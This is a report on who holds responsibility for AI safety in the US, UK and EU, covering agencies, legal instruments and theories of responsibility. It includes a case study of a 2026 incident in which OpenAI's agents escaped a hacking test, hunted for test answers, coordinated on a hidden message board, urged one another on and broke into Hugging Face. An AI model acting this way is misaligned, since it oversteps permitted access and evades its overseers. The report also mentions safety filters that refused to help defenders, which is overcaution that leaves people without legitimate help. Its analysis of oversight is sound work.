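# Who is responsible for AI safety when no single regulator governs it

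## The public bodies and companies involved

AI safety is the work of preventing serious harm from artificial intelligence systems, including harm from accidents, misuse or a system's own unintended behaviour. No single authority is in charge of it in the United States or the United Kingdom. Standards bodies write technical frameworks, and cyber security agencies publish advice. Government institutes test new models with the companies' consent, and the companies decide what to build and when to release it. But the European Union has a law that covers the most capable models and an office to enforce it.

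### Developers, deployers and frontier models

A developer is an organisation that trains a model. It gathers the data, runs the computation that turns the data into a working system, and holds the resulting numbers, called the model's weights. A deployer puts a model, or a product built on it, to use. If a bank answers its customers with a chatbot, the bank is the deployer and the company that trained the chatbot's model is the developer. Some companies are both, such as OpenAI, which trains models and runs ChatGPT.

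Official documents often use another word, "provider". In EU law it covers a company that develops a model and puts it on the market. The *Guidelines for Secure AI System Development*, a joint American and British publication of 2023, use it more broadly. CISA, the US cyber security agency, announced them as advice mainly for providers, including organisations that host a model themselves and those that use someone else's model over the internet, so a provider in this sense may never have trained a model.

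A frontier model is a general-purpose model among the most capable of its time. The term has no fixed boundary, which causes practical problems when a government wants to attach consequences to it. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), an executive order that President Trump signed on 2 June, created an official category, the "covered frontier model", for a voluntary scheme of early government access. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models qualify, based on a classified test of their cyber capabilities. A model that was dangerous only because of its biological capabilities would apparently not qualify. Two months after the order, AI companies were still confused about which models the government meant to review, Gold reported in *‘It feels like early COVID’* for CNN.

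Most frontier developers are American. By May 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and xAI all had voluntary testing agreements with the US government, according to Gold. Meta also trains advanced models. The main Chinese developers, including DeepSeek and Z.ai, publish open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* and the agency's news listings show that American officials have evaluated models from both companies. Because the weights are open, officials don't need the developer's agreement to do this.

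### Safety and security

AI security is narrower than AI safety. It means protecting AI systems from attack and theft, and protecting other systems from attacks that use AI. A foreign spy copying a developer's model weights is a security failure, and the June order cites theft by adversaries as a concern.

An incident from July 2026 is an example of a safety failure. OpenAI disclosed that a system of several AI agents, programs that carry out tasks with little supervision, had escaped its test environment and hacked into another organisation. Gold reported that Anthropic and Meta soon described similar incidents. The harm came from the system's own behaviour, not from an outsider attacking OpenAI or misusing its product. For the organisation that was hacked, it was also a security breach. This is why AI safety and security overlap, and why the same agencies work in both.

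Governments have not distinguished carefully between AI safety and AI security. In February 2025 the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. Computing's *UK's AI Safety Institute drops 'safety'* took this to mean that the institute would stop working on bias and free speech and concentrate on cyber security and crime, although Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, insisted that its work "won't change". The institute still describes its subject broadly, as the risks of advanced AI, so its name does not reliably indicate its remit.

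### The instruments, from weakest to strongest

The ways public bodies and companies can influence a developer differ mostly in what happens if the developer ignores them.

| Instrument | Who can issue it | What happens to someone who ignores it |
|---|---|---|
| Guidance: published advice | Any public body or industry group | Nothing in law |
| Standard: an agreed specification or method to check against | Standards bodies, national or international | Nothing, unless a law or contract requires compliance |
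| Commitment: a public promise | A company, alone or with others | Criticism and lost trust; usually no legal penalty |
| Contract: terms of a deal | Any buyer and seller, governments included | The other side can walk away or sue |
| Directive: a binding order | A public authority with a statutory power to give it | A breach of legal duty, with penalties that depend on the statute |
| Statute: a law | Congress, a US state, the UK Parliament, the EU's legislators | Fines, court orders, sometimes prosecution |
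| Licence: permission needed in advance | A regulator that a statute has empowered | The activity is illegal without it |

The order is rough, because a detailed standard written into a contract can bind a company more tightly than a vaguely worded statute. But the ladder does show that most AI safety activity takes place on the lower rungs.

The joint American and British guidelines are guidance, whereas the accord that Trump announced with leading AI companies on 29 September 2026 is the newest example of a commitment. Robles (2026) reported in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* that the vice president used the occasion to praise working with AI companies instead of regulating them. Trump asked the companies for "tremendous self-policing", and six weeks later the administration had still not explained how it would monitor the companies, according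 to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report.

Governments can influence AI developers through contracts because they are large customers. NIST has announced that the US government's testing centre has an agreement with the General Services Administration, which buys goods and services for federal agencies, to support the evaluation of AI at the point of purchase. A developer that dislikes the terms can decline to sell to the government and still release its model to everyone else.

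Directives are stronger, but the best-known kind, CISA's Binding Operational Directives, bind federal civilian agencies and not private companies. In the June order, Trump instructed CISA to issue such directives to speed up the defence of civilian government computers. Statutes can bind AI developers, as the EU's AI Act does and as California's law on frontier models does within limits.

Neither country requires a licence to train or release a frontier model, and nor does the EU, whose AI Act imposes duties on developers without requiring prior approval. By contrast, a company cannot ordinarily sell a new drug until a regulator has approved it.

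### The public bodies

Seven bodies recur throughout the debate. Only one of them has legal power over the developers of frontier models as such.

| Body | Parent | Task | Legal power over developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), US | Department of Commerce | Measurement science, technical standards and frameworks | None. Its AI publications are voluntary |
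| Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), US | NIST | Tests models for national security risks and acts as industry's contact point in government | None. It tests by agreement |
| Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), US | Department of Homeland Security | Defends civilian government networks and advises operators of critical infrastructure | None over model releases. Its directives bind federal civilian agencies |
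| National Security Agency (NSA), US | Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War | Signals intelligence and the protection of classified systems. It also decides which models count as "covered" | None to block a release. Developers join the access scheme voluntarily |
| National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), UK | GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency | Publishes security advice and helps organisations respond to attacks | None. It advises |
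| AI Security Institute (AISI), UK | Cabinet Office | Researches the risks of advanced AI and tests models | None. It tests by agreement |
| AI Office, EU | European Commission | Supervises general-purpose models under the AI Act | Can demand information and evaluate models. The Commission can impose fines and restrict or withdraw a model |

CAISI has had three names in three years. The Biden administration announced it in November 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute. The Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025, as the EA Crux Project's *US AI Safety Institute* notes. In autumn 2026 it became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. The last change was part of a wider campaign. Open Magazine's *Trump Announces ‘Super Intelligence Force’ to Coordinate US AI Policy* describes an executive order that replaces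 "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" across the executive branch. This report uses CAISI for the centre under all its names, since the older acronym is still more familiar.

CAISI's work has changed less than its name. NIST lists voluntary agreements with developers and unclassified evaluations of "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons" among the centre's tasks. CAISI is also meant to guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by foreign governments, and to help secure American dominance of international standards. These duties fit oddly with testing, because the same small office examines the companies' products and defends their interests abroad.

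CAISI is very small, with a staff that Gold put at roughly 30. ABC News gives its budget as $10 million a year, about an eighth of AISI's. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, published in July 2026, puts AISI's funding at almost six times CAISI's. This ratio is lower because Transformer counts a federal technology loan that brings CAISI's money for the year to about $15 million. CAISI has no permanent director, and the head of NIST is filling in. Two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had recently asked CAISI's staff to report informally to a White House office.

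More money alone would not give CAISI authority. No statute sets out its responsibilities, and according to Transformer, neither the AI companies nor the rest of the federal government is legally required to listen to it. An administration can rename, redirect or ignore it without asking Congress.

AISI also lacks regulatory powers and has no right to see a model that a company wants to withhold, but it sits closer to the centre of government. It belonged to the *Department for Science, Innovation and Technology* until 2026, when the government abolished the department and divided its work among three others. AISI moved to the Cabinet Office, which supports the prime minister and coordinates policy across Whitehall. The government also created a central AI Taskforce to steer overall strategy. In September 2026 the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute*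 (2026) announced that Leung, previously the institute's chief technology officer, would also advise the taskforce on security. Transformer credits AISI with more influence over other agencies than CAISI has, and points to its partnership with the NCSC.

The EU AI Office oversees developers of general-purpose models under the AI Act. The Act has placed duties on these developers since August 2025, with heavier ones for the most capable models, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them in August 2026. Fines can reach 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The rules also apply to American developers that offer their models in the EU.

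### Where authority lies in late 2026

No American or British body has general authority to license a frontier model or block one on safety grounds. In the United States, the section of the June order that sets up voluntary early access also rules out reading it as authority for a mandatory "licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement".

Governments do have some powers that can stop a model in particular circumstances. In 2026 the US Commerce Department used export controls, which restrict the supply of sensitive technology to foreigners, to force Anthropic to withdraw two models, Mythos and Fable. The government and the company later settled the matter, and the models went on wide release. Existing regulators also keep their ordinary powers. The US Federal Trade Commission can pursue a company that deceives consumers, and the UK's Information Commissioner can act against one that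 misuses personal data, whether or not AI is involved. None of these powers comes with a duty to judge whether a new model is safe.

Gold reported that the Office of the National Cyber Director, the Commerce Department, the Treasury and the Pentagon all have a part in the US government's oversight of AI, and that officials defend spreading responsibility this widely as suited to a technology that touches so many industries. The June order also divides responsibility. It has the Treasury form a clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities, has the NSA decide which models count as covered, and leaves NIST, CAISI's parent, in a consulting role.

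In October, Trump put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge of a new "Super Intelligence Force". Its members include the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission and the Pentagon's chief technology officer. The group reports to Trump and the White House chief of staff, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). Its announced job is to coordinate the federal effort and consult companies and the public. Trump did not announce any power for it to approve or stop a model.

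In June a US House committee advanced a bill to put CAISI into law, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). Transformer reported that the bill would also raise the centre's funding to $20 million and order a study of whether it needs more authority. A draft by Senate negotiators would go further by imposing a duty of care on AI companies and letting the federal government block unsafe models, while overriding state AI laws, according to Stan (2026) in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*. Neither proposal has become law. In Britain, *The UK's AI Security Institute* (Taylor, 2026) found that calls for regulation were growing louder, while the institute still depended on the companies' cooperation.

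## What it means to be responsible for AI safety

People in the AI debate describe developers, governments and testing institutes as "responsible" for safety, but the word has at least five meanings. Two people who seem to disagree about who is responsible may be using it in different senses.

### Five senses of responsibility

Causal responsibility means having brought about a harm or contributed to it. A courier who delivers a parcel with a bomb inside helps to cause the explosion. But if nothing about the parcel looked suspicious, the courier could not have prevented the explosion, broke no duty and owes nobody damages.

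Capacity is the ability to prevent a harm. A locksmith could prevent some burglaries by fitting better locks on every door in a street. But the locksmith doesn't cause the burglaries that still happen, and has no duty to work for free to stop them.

Forward-looking responsibility is the duty to prevent a harm before it happens. A lifeguard has this duty all afternoon, even if nobody gets into difficulty. Someone can also have the duty without being able to carry it out. For example, a food inspector may have a legal duty to check 500 restaurants a year but only enough time for 50. Many philosophers hold that nobody can have a duty to do the impossible. On that view, the inspector only has to choose the 50 sensibly, and whoever set the inspection budget is responsible for the rest.

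Accountability means having to explain one's conduct to someone who can impose consequences. By British convention, a minister answers to Parliament for the department's mistakes, including those the minister knew nothing about and could not have stopped.

Liability is a legal duty to pay or be punished for a harm. In English and American law, a delivery firm usually has to pay when one of its drivers crashes carelessly at work, even if the firm trained and supervised the driver well. Someone can also fail in a moral duty without being liable. In most American states, a strong swimmer who watches a stranger drown is not liable, though almost everyone would say the swimmer should have helped.

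Research on AI risk tends to combine several of these senses. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, define responsibility by capability (who can address a risk), obligation (who should) and causal influence (whose failure to act would let the harm happen). This definition suits a survey about who ought to act next, but it leaves out accountability and liability. The 272 experts in the survey rated developers and governance bodies as the most responsible, but those ratings don't establish who should pay after an accident.

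### Many hands and accountability sinks

Responsibility is hard to assign when many people contribute to one outcome. The political theorist Dennis Thompson named this "the problem of many hands" in a 1980 article on the moral responsibility of public officials. So many officials contribute to a government decision, and in such different ways, that it can be hard to say who is at fault for the result, even when all the facts are known.

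Thompson preferred to judge officials one at a time, asking whether the outcome depended on something they did or failed to do, and whether ignorance or compulsion excuses them. Ignorance is a poor excuse for an official who ought to have known. Thompson rejected two familiar alternatives. Blaming the person at the top of the hierarchy excuses the advisers and administrators whose work was decisive, and senior officials often have little control over what happens below them. Holding the whole group responsible leaves no individual answerable for anything in particular.

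An accountability sink makes the problem worse. The economist Dan Davies popularised the term in *The Unaccountability Machine* (2024). It describes an arrangement in which a decision comes from a rule or process, so the people it hurts can't reach anyone with the power to change it. For example, a passenger whose flight is cancelled complains to an airline employee who didn't write the policy and can't change it. The managers who wrote it never hear the complaint.

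When several organisations share responsibility for AI safety, it can in practice belong to none of them, even if nobody designed it that way. After a harmful release, a developer might truthfully say that a government institute had tested the model, the institute that it had no power to stop the release, and the deployer that it had relied on them both.

Sharing responsibility does not necessarily leave each party with less of it. The philosopher Robert Nozick argued in 1974 that responsibility is unlike a bucket, which holds less each time someone takes a portion out. If two engineers each notice a crack in a bridge and neither reports it, each has completely failed in their duty, even though the other also kept quiet.

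This reply works better for duties than for money. Damages are a limited sum that wrongdoers may have to divide, although courts can sometimes make each of them liable for the whole amount and leave them to divide it among themselves. The reply also concerns what people owe, which can differ from what they do. In a 1968 experiment by the psychologists John Darley and Bibb Latané, students heard over an intercom what sounded like another student having a seizure. Of those who thought nobody else could hear it, 85% went for help before the recording ended, compared with 31% of those who thought four others were listening. Organisations that share a duty to prevent harm from AI therefore have good reason to agree in advance which of them acts first.

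### The Hugging Face breach

The escape of OpenAI's agents in July 2026 is a hard test for these distinctions, because several organisations had some part in it and nobody intended the harm. The victim was Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for others to share. On 16 July, Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) announced that an autonomous system of AI agents had broken into part of its infrastructure. The company did not know whose model was behind it. Five days later OpenAI (2026) said that its own models had done it during an internal test of their hacking ability. A fuller account followed on 26 August in OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and an accompanying technical report. The two companies' statements give this sequence:

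| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team sees an agent using an improvised message board, and cases of agents using the internet when they should have had no access |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool flags suspicious activity. Responders trace it to a hacking test, and on-call staff advise that the test need not stop |
| 4–7 July | Heavy agent activity knocks out an internal service. OpenAI opens a security incident, makes repairs and resumes its hacking tests |
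| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face's production systems |
| 16 July | Hugging Face, having detected and contained the intrusion, discloses it and says that it has told law enforcement |
| 17 July | OpenAI contacts Hugging Face as a customer, to find out whether the breach has affected its own data |
| 19 July | An alert about unusual activity inside OpenAI's own systems starts an investigation. OpenAI begins stopping the test |
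| 20 July | The two companies compare evidence and connect their investigations |
| 21 July | OpenAI tells the public that its models were involved |
| 25 July | OpenAI halts all training and use of the main model involved |

The test, ExploitGym, measures whether a model can find and exploit security flaws. OpenAI ran it with weaker safeguards than its public products have, to measure the models' full ability. The agents were looking for the test's answers, but OpenAI found that the break-in did not raise their scores.

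Roughly 700 agents attacked Hugging Face over six days, and about 1,200 exchanged messages and files, according to the outside review described in the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026). OpenAI reported that the agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face said on 16 July that it had found no tampering with the public models and datasets on its site.

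A New York Times story, carried in Business Standard as *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (2026), reported that two OpenAI employees had emailed top executives months earlier to say that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. Executives answered that the tests had to move as quickly as possible so the models could come out on time. The employees said that no new security protocols followed.

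The emails do not show that anyone predicted an attack on another company. The model that did most of the damage was a research prototype that OpenAI never meant to release, so release dates may not explain how the company handled that test. But the employees had identified the right weakness. OpenAI says the monitors it uses to check models' written reasoning were not running on the tests in the incident. According to a Chinese-language summary by 杨 (2026), *消息称 AI 失控前 OpenAI 已接到员工警告，但高层选择无视*, an OpenAI spokesman told the Times that the company takes every safety concern seriously and has internal channels for raising them, but recognises that it needs to improve faster.

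OpenAI's statement of 21 July credited its own security team with discovering the activity. This is accurate for the intrusion into OpenAI's network, but Hugging Face discovered the intrusion into its own systems. Hugging Face had already closed the flaws, rebuilt the affected machines and begun replacing its credentials by the time OpenAI made the connection and supplied the attacker's identity.

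Hugging Face also did much of its investigation without the leading American developers' models. Its staff first tried to analyse the attack with commercial models, but the models' safety filters could not distinguish defenders from attackers and blocked the work. Hugging Face then used GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from Z.ai, to go through more than 17,000 recorded events, and hired outside forensic specialists. OpenAI brought in the security firm CrowdStrike to check its findings, and told the vendor about the software flaws its agents had exploited.

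### Responsibility for the breach

OpenAI has the strongest causal responsibility. It trained the models, chose the test, reduced the safeguards and restarted testing after the trouble in early July. Its choices also shaped what the agents did. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had solved, and OpenAI found that these 198 made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with one another during the incident. Training may also have contributed. Sabin (2026) noted in *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* that OpenAI's training had sometimes rewarded models for getting results in ways the company had not intended.

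OpenAI was better able than anyone else to prevent the breach. Its staff could have stopped the test on 27 June. OpenAI estimates that its late-August monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. That estimate may overstate what its tools could have done in July, since the company had meanwhile used the incident to improve its monitors. OpenAI also found that adding ChatGPT's standard instructions and software controls could make the model over 100 times less likely to break into infrastructure during the test.

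OpenAI had a reason to leave out some protections, because a test of maximum hacking ability needs a model that does not refuse to hack. But that reason doesn't explain the missing monitors, since OpenAI can watch a model's reasoning without reducing its abilities.

OpenAI's two August documents differ on whether it also had a duty to prevent the breach. In the technical report, OpenAI says that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", which concedes only that it was able to respond sooner. In the blog post published the same day, it says that they "should have", which concedes a duty. The blog post's wording fits the evidence better. Barry (2026), in *OpenAI accidentally hacked Hugging Face*, argued that expert assessments and hacking benchmarks had already given reason to expect frontier models to be capable of such an attack. Knowing that a model can do something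 does not mean expecting it to try, but in May OpenAI's own staff had seen agents breaking the rules on internet access.

It is harder to say to whom OpenAI is accountable. The company explained itself at length in public, and its own Safety and Security Committee oversaw its review, but neither meant answering to an outsider who could impose consequences. That kind of pressure came later from several sources, including a Senate inquiry, reported in September in *Hawley probes OpenAI over Hugging Face breach* (Kapko, 2026), and a subpoena from Alabama's attorney general. In October, *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks* (Johnson, 2026) found that existing law might not give a clear answer on liability. American anti-hacking law generally depends on whether a person meant to gain access without permission, and no one at OpenAI appears to have meant to do so.

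Hugging Face played a small causal role in the attack because the agents used flaws in its systems. Some of those flaws were previously unknown, which limited the company's ability to prevent the attack. It still had a duty to keep its users' data safe, and it acted on that duty by disclosing the breach within days, promising to contact anyone affected and apologising for the disruption. Hugging Face has reason to improve its security, but its share of responsibility does not reduce OpenAI's.

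The public agencies did not cause the breach, except in the loose sense that stricter oversight might have prevented it. They had some relevant knowledge. OpenAI's July statement cites tests by Britain's AISI showing that models such as GPT-5.6 Sol, the second model in the incident, were increasingly able to carry out long hacking operations. But AISI had no power to set the conditions for an American company's own tests. CAISI was weaker still. Gold reported that after CAISI announced new testing agreements in May, the White House told it to step back and stop communicating with the public, and barred it from meetings with other agencies. A stronger CAISI would not necessarily have helped, because pre-release testing would probably have missed a prototype that OpenAI had no plans to release.

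No American agency had a clear duty to supervise what happened inside OpenAI's test environment. The FBI is a partial exception, because it ordinarily investigates computer intrusions after they happen. *Did OpenAI underplay or overstate 'unprecedented cyber incident'?* (Combs, 2026) reports that the FBI declined to comment in July. Gold found little consensus in the White House about who in the executive branch is ultimately responsible for overseeing AI. This arrangement is an accountability sink, because each agency can truthfully say that the problem belonged to another.

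The model is the strangest case. It caused the break-in in the plainest sense, since its agents carried it out, and there is some evidence that it could have done otherwise. According to OpenAI, some agents came across the message board, called the activity there unethical and declined to take part. Another agent stopped because attacking Hugging Face seemed to be outside its task, then continued when a different agent posted a message telling it to go ahead.

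Philosophers dispute whether a system of this kind can have a duty, but it cannot be held accountable or liable. It has no legal personality, so nobody can sue it, and it has no money to pay damages. OpenAI contained the danger by deactivating and encrypting the prototype, but that did not hold anyone accountable. News reports that OpenAI's AI "went rogue" describe the agents' behaviour fairly, but the phrase is misleading about responsibility because it blames the only participant that cannot answer for anything and draws attention away from the staff who let the test continue.

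Nobody acted as an independent safety investigator with a legal right to see the evidence and the authority to say when testing could resume. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, an AI safety research group, came closest. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) spent six days on OpenAI's premises for *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. They said that, except where they noted otherwise, the company had removed nothing important to their conclusions.

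The investigators were there at OpenAI's request, and they examined the agents' behaviour rather than the managers' decisions. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reported that OpenAI limited them to events between 7 and 13 July. The investigators' own page gives a longer period, from 26 June to 13 July. Both periods exclude the sighting in late May, which OpenAI's staff did not pass on to the people who later handled the incident. Fortune's dates would also exclude the 27 June decision to let the test continue.

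In the weeks after the breach, METR urged companies to log such incidents and have the most serious ones investigated, ideally by independent researchers, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, concluded that state reporting laws arguably did not require OpenAI to disclose the breach at all. In July they listed questions that the company had yet to answer, including whether it had seen similar incidents before. OpenAI voluntarily answered that question in August. By contrast, the National Transportation Safety Board has a statutory duty to investigate airliner crashes in the United States, whether or not the airline asks it to.

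## The argument that developers hold primary responsibility

OpenAI was better placed than anyone else to prevent the Hugging Face breach. Many people think the same is true of developers in general, and conclude that developers have primary responsibility for AI safety. This means the duty to act first and do the most, which others may support but do not take over. The argument has five premises:

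1. Developers make the design choices that create or limit the risk.
2. They know most about the model.
3. They can prevent harm most cheaply, and for everyone downstream at once.
4. They profit from the risk.
5. Whoever meets these four conditions should act first.

The argument combines several conditions because each alone is a weak basis for responsibility. The locksmith described earlier could have prevented burglaries but did not cause them, and the courier helped cause an explosion but could not have known it would happen. A developer differs from both because it builds the model and has the best chance of finding out what the model can do.

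The conclusion is about who is responsible for preventing harm. Who should pay when prevention fails is a separate question, although some of the same reasons are relevant to it.

### Who holds this view

The NCSC and CISA made a version of this argument about security in their 2023 guidelines, which the Australian Cyber Security Centre (2023) also published as a partner agency. They argued that users usually cannot see or understand enough of an AI system to manage its risks, so suppliers of AI components should take responsibility for the security of users further down the supply chain. The phrase "primary responsibility" comes from *CISA, UK NCSC, and 17 Other Countries Issue Landmark Joint Guidelines*, a summary by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine. The firm linked the guidelines to the US National Cybersecurity Strategy, in which the Biden administration called for moving responsibility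 for software security from users to producers.

The agencies' position is narrower than the argument above because it covers only security. It also applies to every supplier in the chain, so a small company that builds a medical chatbot on someone else's model owes its customers the same care that the model's developer owes the company.

Some legal scholars also want developers to pay for harm. Weil, in *Your AI Breaks It?*, compares frontier AI development to blasting with dynamite or keeping a pet tiger. The law holds people strictly liable for such activities, meaning they must compensate victims even if they were careful. Ramakrishnan (2026), in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, prefers negligence law, under which a developer pays only if it failed to take reasonable care, partly because risky activities can also benefit outsiders and negligence law takes better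 account of those benefits.

### Design choices and knowledge

Developers choose a model's training data, its size, the requests it should refuse, its default settings and its release date. In the survey by Saeri and colleagues, one expert rated developers primarily responsible because such decisions "directly impact the outputs and systemic risks".

But developers do not choose every capability. Another expert in the survey said that dangerous capabilities are a by-product of making AI systems larger and are therefore hard to predict and control. This weakens the claim that developers design the risk, but it does little to excuse them, because a developer that trains a larger model without knowing what it will be able to do has chosen to take that risk.

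Deployers also make design choices. A bank, for example, decides whether its chatbot can only answer questions or can also move money. The first premise is therefore true of the model but only partly true of the product that reaches the public.

The premise about knowledge is also mostly true. Only the developer has seen all the training data, the internal test results and the versions it never released. But some of this advantage comes from secrecy. In *Catastrophic Liability*, Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025) argue that many AI companies are not open enough about their safety measures, testing and governance. If a developer published more, outsiders would close some of the knowledge gap, but nobody would think the developer less responsible. The gap is a reason for developers to disclose what they know as well as to act on it.

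Developers may also know less about risks than they should. Ramakrishnan warns that the threat of lawsuits can discourage them from investigating risks and disclosing what they find. A future plaintiff could use a memo describing a danger as evidence, and a company can avoid creating that evidence by not running the test. Liability could therefore reduce the knowledge that makes developers the right people to act first. For this reason, Ramakrishnan concludes that liability after harm occurs is not enough on its own and that governments urgently need to regulate in advance.

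### The cheapest cost avoider

The premise about cost comes from the economic analysis of accident law. In *The Costs of Accidents* (1970), the American legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued that the law should minimise the combined cost of accidents and of avoiding them. Preventing every accident would be too expensive, since the only sure way to end car crashes is to give up cars. Calabresi proposed that losses should fall on the "cheapest cost avoider", the party that could avoid the accident at the lowest cost. That party then has a reason to take every precaution that costs less than the harm it prevents, and it pays for the accidents that remain.

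The cheapest cost avoider can be someone other than the party whose activity does the damage. The online essay *Principles For Product Liability (With Application To AI)* uses the example of a steam train that sets fire to crops. If the cheapest way to avoid fires is for the farmer to plant something less flammable, such as clover, it might seem sensible to put most of the liability on the farmer.

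An AI developer can fix a flaw for all its customers at once. Suppose that 2,000 businesses rent the same model, and that the model tends to follow instructions hidden in documents it reads. The developer could retrain the model for $5 million. If each business instead built its own filter for $20,000, the total would be $40 million. The developer is the cheapest cost avoider whenever its fix costs less than all the local fixes combined, and its advantage grows with every new customer who would otherwise need a local fix.

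Now suppose the problem is agents with access to accounts they don't need. Each business can restrict its own agent for $20,000, which again comes to $40 million. To do this itself, the developer would have to study 2,000 unfamiliar computer systems at perhaps $50,000 each, or $100 million in total. This time the businesses are the cheapest cost avoiders. These invented figures illustrate how the cheapest cost avoider can change from one safeguard to the next, even for the same model and customers.

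Some accidents are also cheapest to prevent when two parties each do something, so looking for a single cheapest party can be a mistake. If retraining a model stops 90% of attacks that use hidden instructions, and a bank's payment limits stop 90% of the rest, only one attack in a hundred succeeds. This assumes that attacks that get past the model are no better than others at getting past the bank's limits. Stopping 99% of attacks by retraining alone might cost far more, or be impossible.

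Another drawback of building a safeguard into a model is that it applies to every user. In July, for example, commercial models refused to help Hugging Face's staff analyse the attack on their own company.

Saeri and colleagues argue that safeguards on the model itself can reduce many risks at once, and that for the most severe harms, action by deployers or users would come too late or on too small a scale. This is convincing for a model that could help someone make a weapon, because a single careless deployer would be enough to allow the harm. The premise about cost is well reasoned for the most dangerous capabilities, but the researchers did not ask in their survey which safeguards work or what they cost.

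### Profit and the duty to act

Calabresi's idea relies on the cheapest cost avoider bearing the loss, but developers often don't bear it. LawAI, a legal research institute, distinguishes harm to users from harm to third parties. Harmed users can switch to a competitor or demand compensation, which gives companies some reason to invest in safety. Third parties don't have this leverage because they were never customers.

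LawAI's analysis supports the premise that developers profit from risks that others bear, but the same premise applies equally to deployers and users. For example, a bank that replaces call-centre staff with an AI agent also gains from the risk. Profit therefore does not distinguish developers from the others, though it gives everyone who gains a reason to contribute to safety.

An essay in Lawfare points out that no single firm could cover the damages of a large enough catastrophe, and cites an estimate that the coronavirus pandemic cost the United States $16 trillion. For harms of this size, a developer's efforts at prevention matter much more than its promise to pay. Once the damages exceed everything a company owns, the threat of paying more has no effect on its behaviour. The essay proposes making frontier AI companies jointly liable for whatever an individual firm cannot pay, which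 would also give them a reason to watch one another.

The fifth premise is a moral principle, and it is persuasive when one party meets all four conditions, as the developer usually does for the general capabilities of a frontier model. But different parties can meet different conditions. A volunteer who releases a free model makes the design choices but earns nothing, and may know less about the model's dangers than a large company that adopts it. The principle does not rank the conditions, but ability and knowledge should probably count most when deciding who acts first, because a duty that nobody can carry out prevents no harm. Profit matters more when deciding who should bear the cost.

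### Context, open weights and the state

Critics of this argument point out that deployers and users know the context in which a model is used. A hospital knows what its nurses are likely to do with a wrong answer, and a bank knows which payments are normal for a customer. The developer may not know that its model is being used to answer nurses' questions or check payments.

This objection is correct for harms that depend on the setting, and the deployer should act first on those. But the deployer cannot retrain a model it rents, and its knowledge of the context is useful only if the developer tells it how the model fails. The developer also cannot claim to be unaware of uses it advertises.

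After releasing an open-weight model, the developer can no longer monitor use, withdraw the model or make people install a corrected version, and a user can train the refusals out of their own copy. The UK government acknowledges part of this difficulty in its voluntary *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* (2025), under which open-source developers count as developers but some of the provisions are less applicable to them.

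Those who hold developers responsible usually reply that developers choose to publish a model's weights while still in full control of it, and should test it more thoroughly beforehand because they will get no second chance. That is right about the period before release, but the objection that developers lose control has real force afterwards, when they can do little to watch for misuse or repair flaws. Those tasks pass to the organisations that run the model, whether or not they can do them well.

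Other critics say that protecting the public is the state's duty. One expert in the survey by Saeri and colleagues held governance bodies even more responsible than private companies, because "it ultimately falls on them to protect the public". The state, unlike a developer, can impose the same rule on every company and punish those that break it. It may also have to pay for a catastrophe that bankrupts the developer.

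The state also has a duty to keep AI safe, but that doesn't remove the developer's. A carmaker that finds a faulty brake should fix it before any official asks, even though Parliament can require safe cars. A government can demand that a developer repair a model, but it relies on the developer to retrain it. If the state has failed to write adequate rules, it has neglected its own duty, and the developer still has to prevent the harm it can foresee.

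### Acting first and judging alone

The most serious objection is that developers have a conflict of interest. They earn revenue when they release a model and may lose customers to a rival if they delay, and their own employees decide whether the model is safe. They also choose the tests and see the results first.

This is a good reason not to let a developer be the only judge of whether it has done enough, but it doesn't relieve the developer of the duty to act first. Similarly, a restaurant owner should clean the kitchen without waiting for the inspector who rates its hygiene.

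An outside examiner with access to a developer's documents and model can learn much of what the developer knows, but the developer still has an interest in the result, however much it shares. This weakens the argument, which defenders of self-regulation might make, that developers are the best judges of their models because they know most about them. Ramakrishnan therefore wants government institutions or neutral experts to have the power to make sure that developers investigate and reduce risks properly.

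The EU moved in this direction in August, when the Commission's enforcement powers took effect (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). Those powers do not guarantee that officials will know when to use them. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026) reports that Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament who helped steer the AI Act through it, complained that the EU had learned of the Hugging Face breach from a company's blog post. The breach came a few weeks before the powers took effect, but the same thing could happen again, because an outside judge still relies on the developer, a victim or a whistleblower to learn that something has gone wrong.

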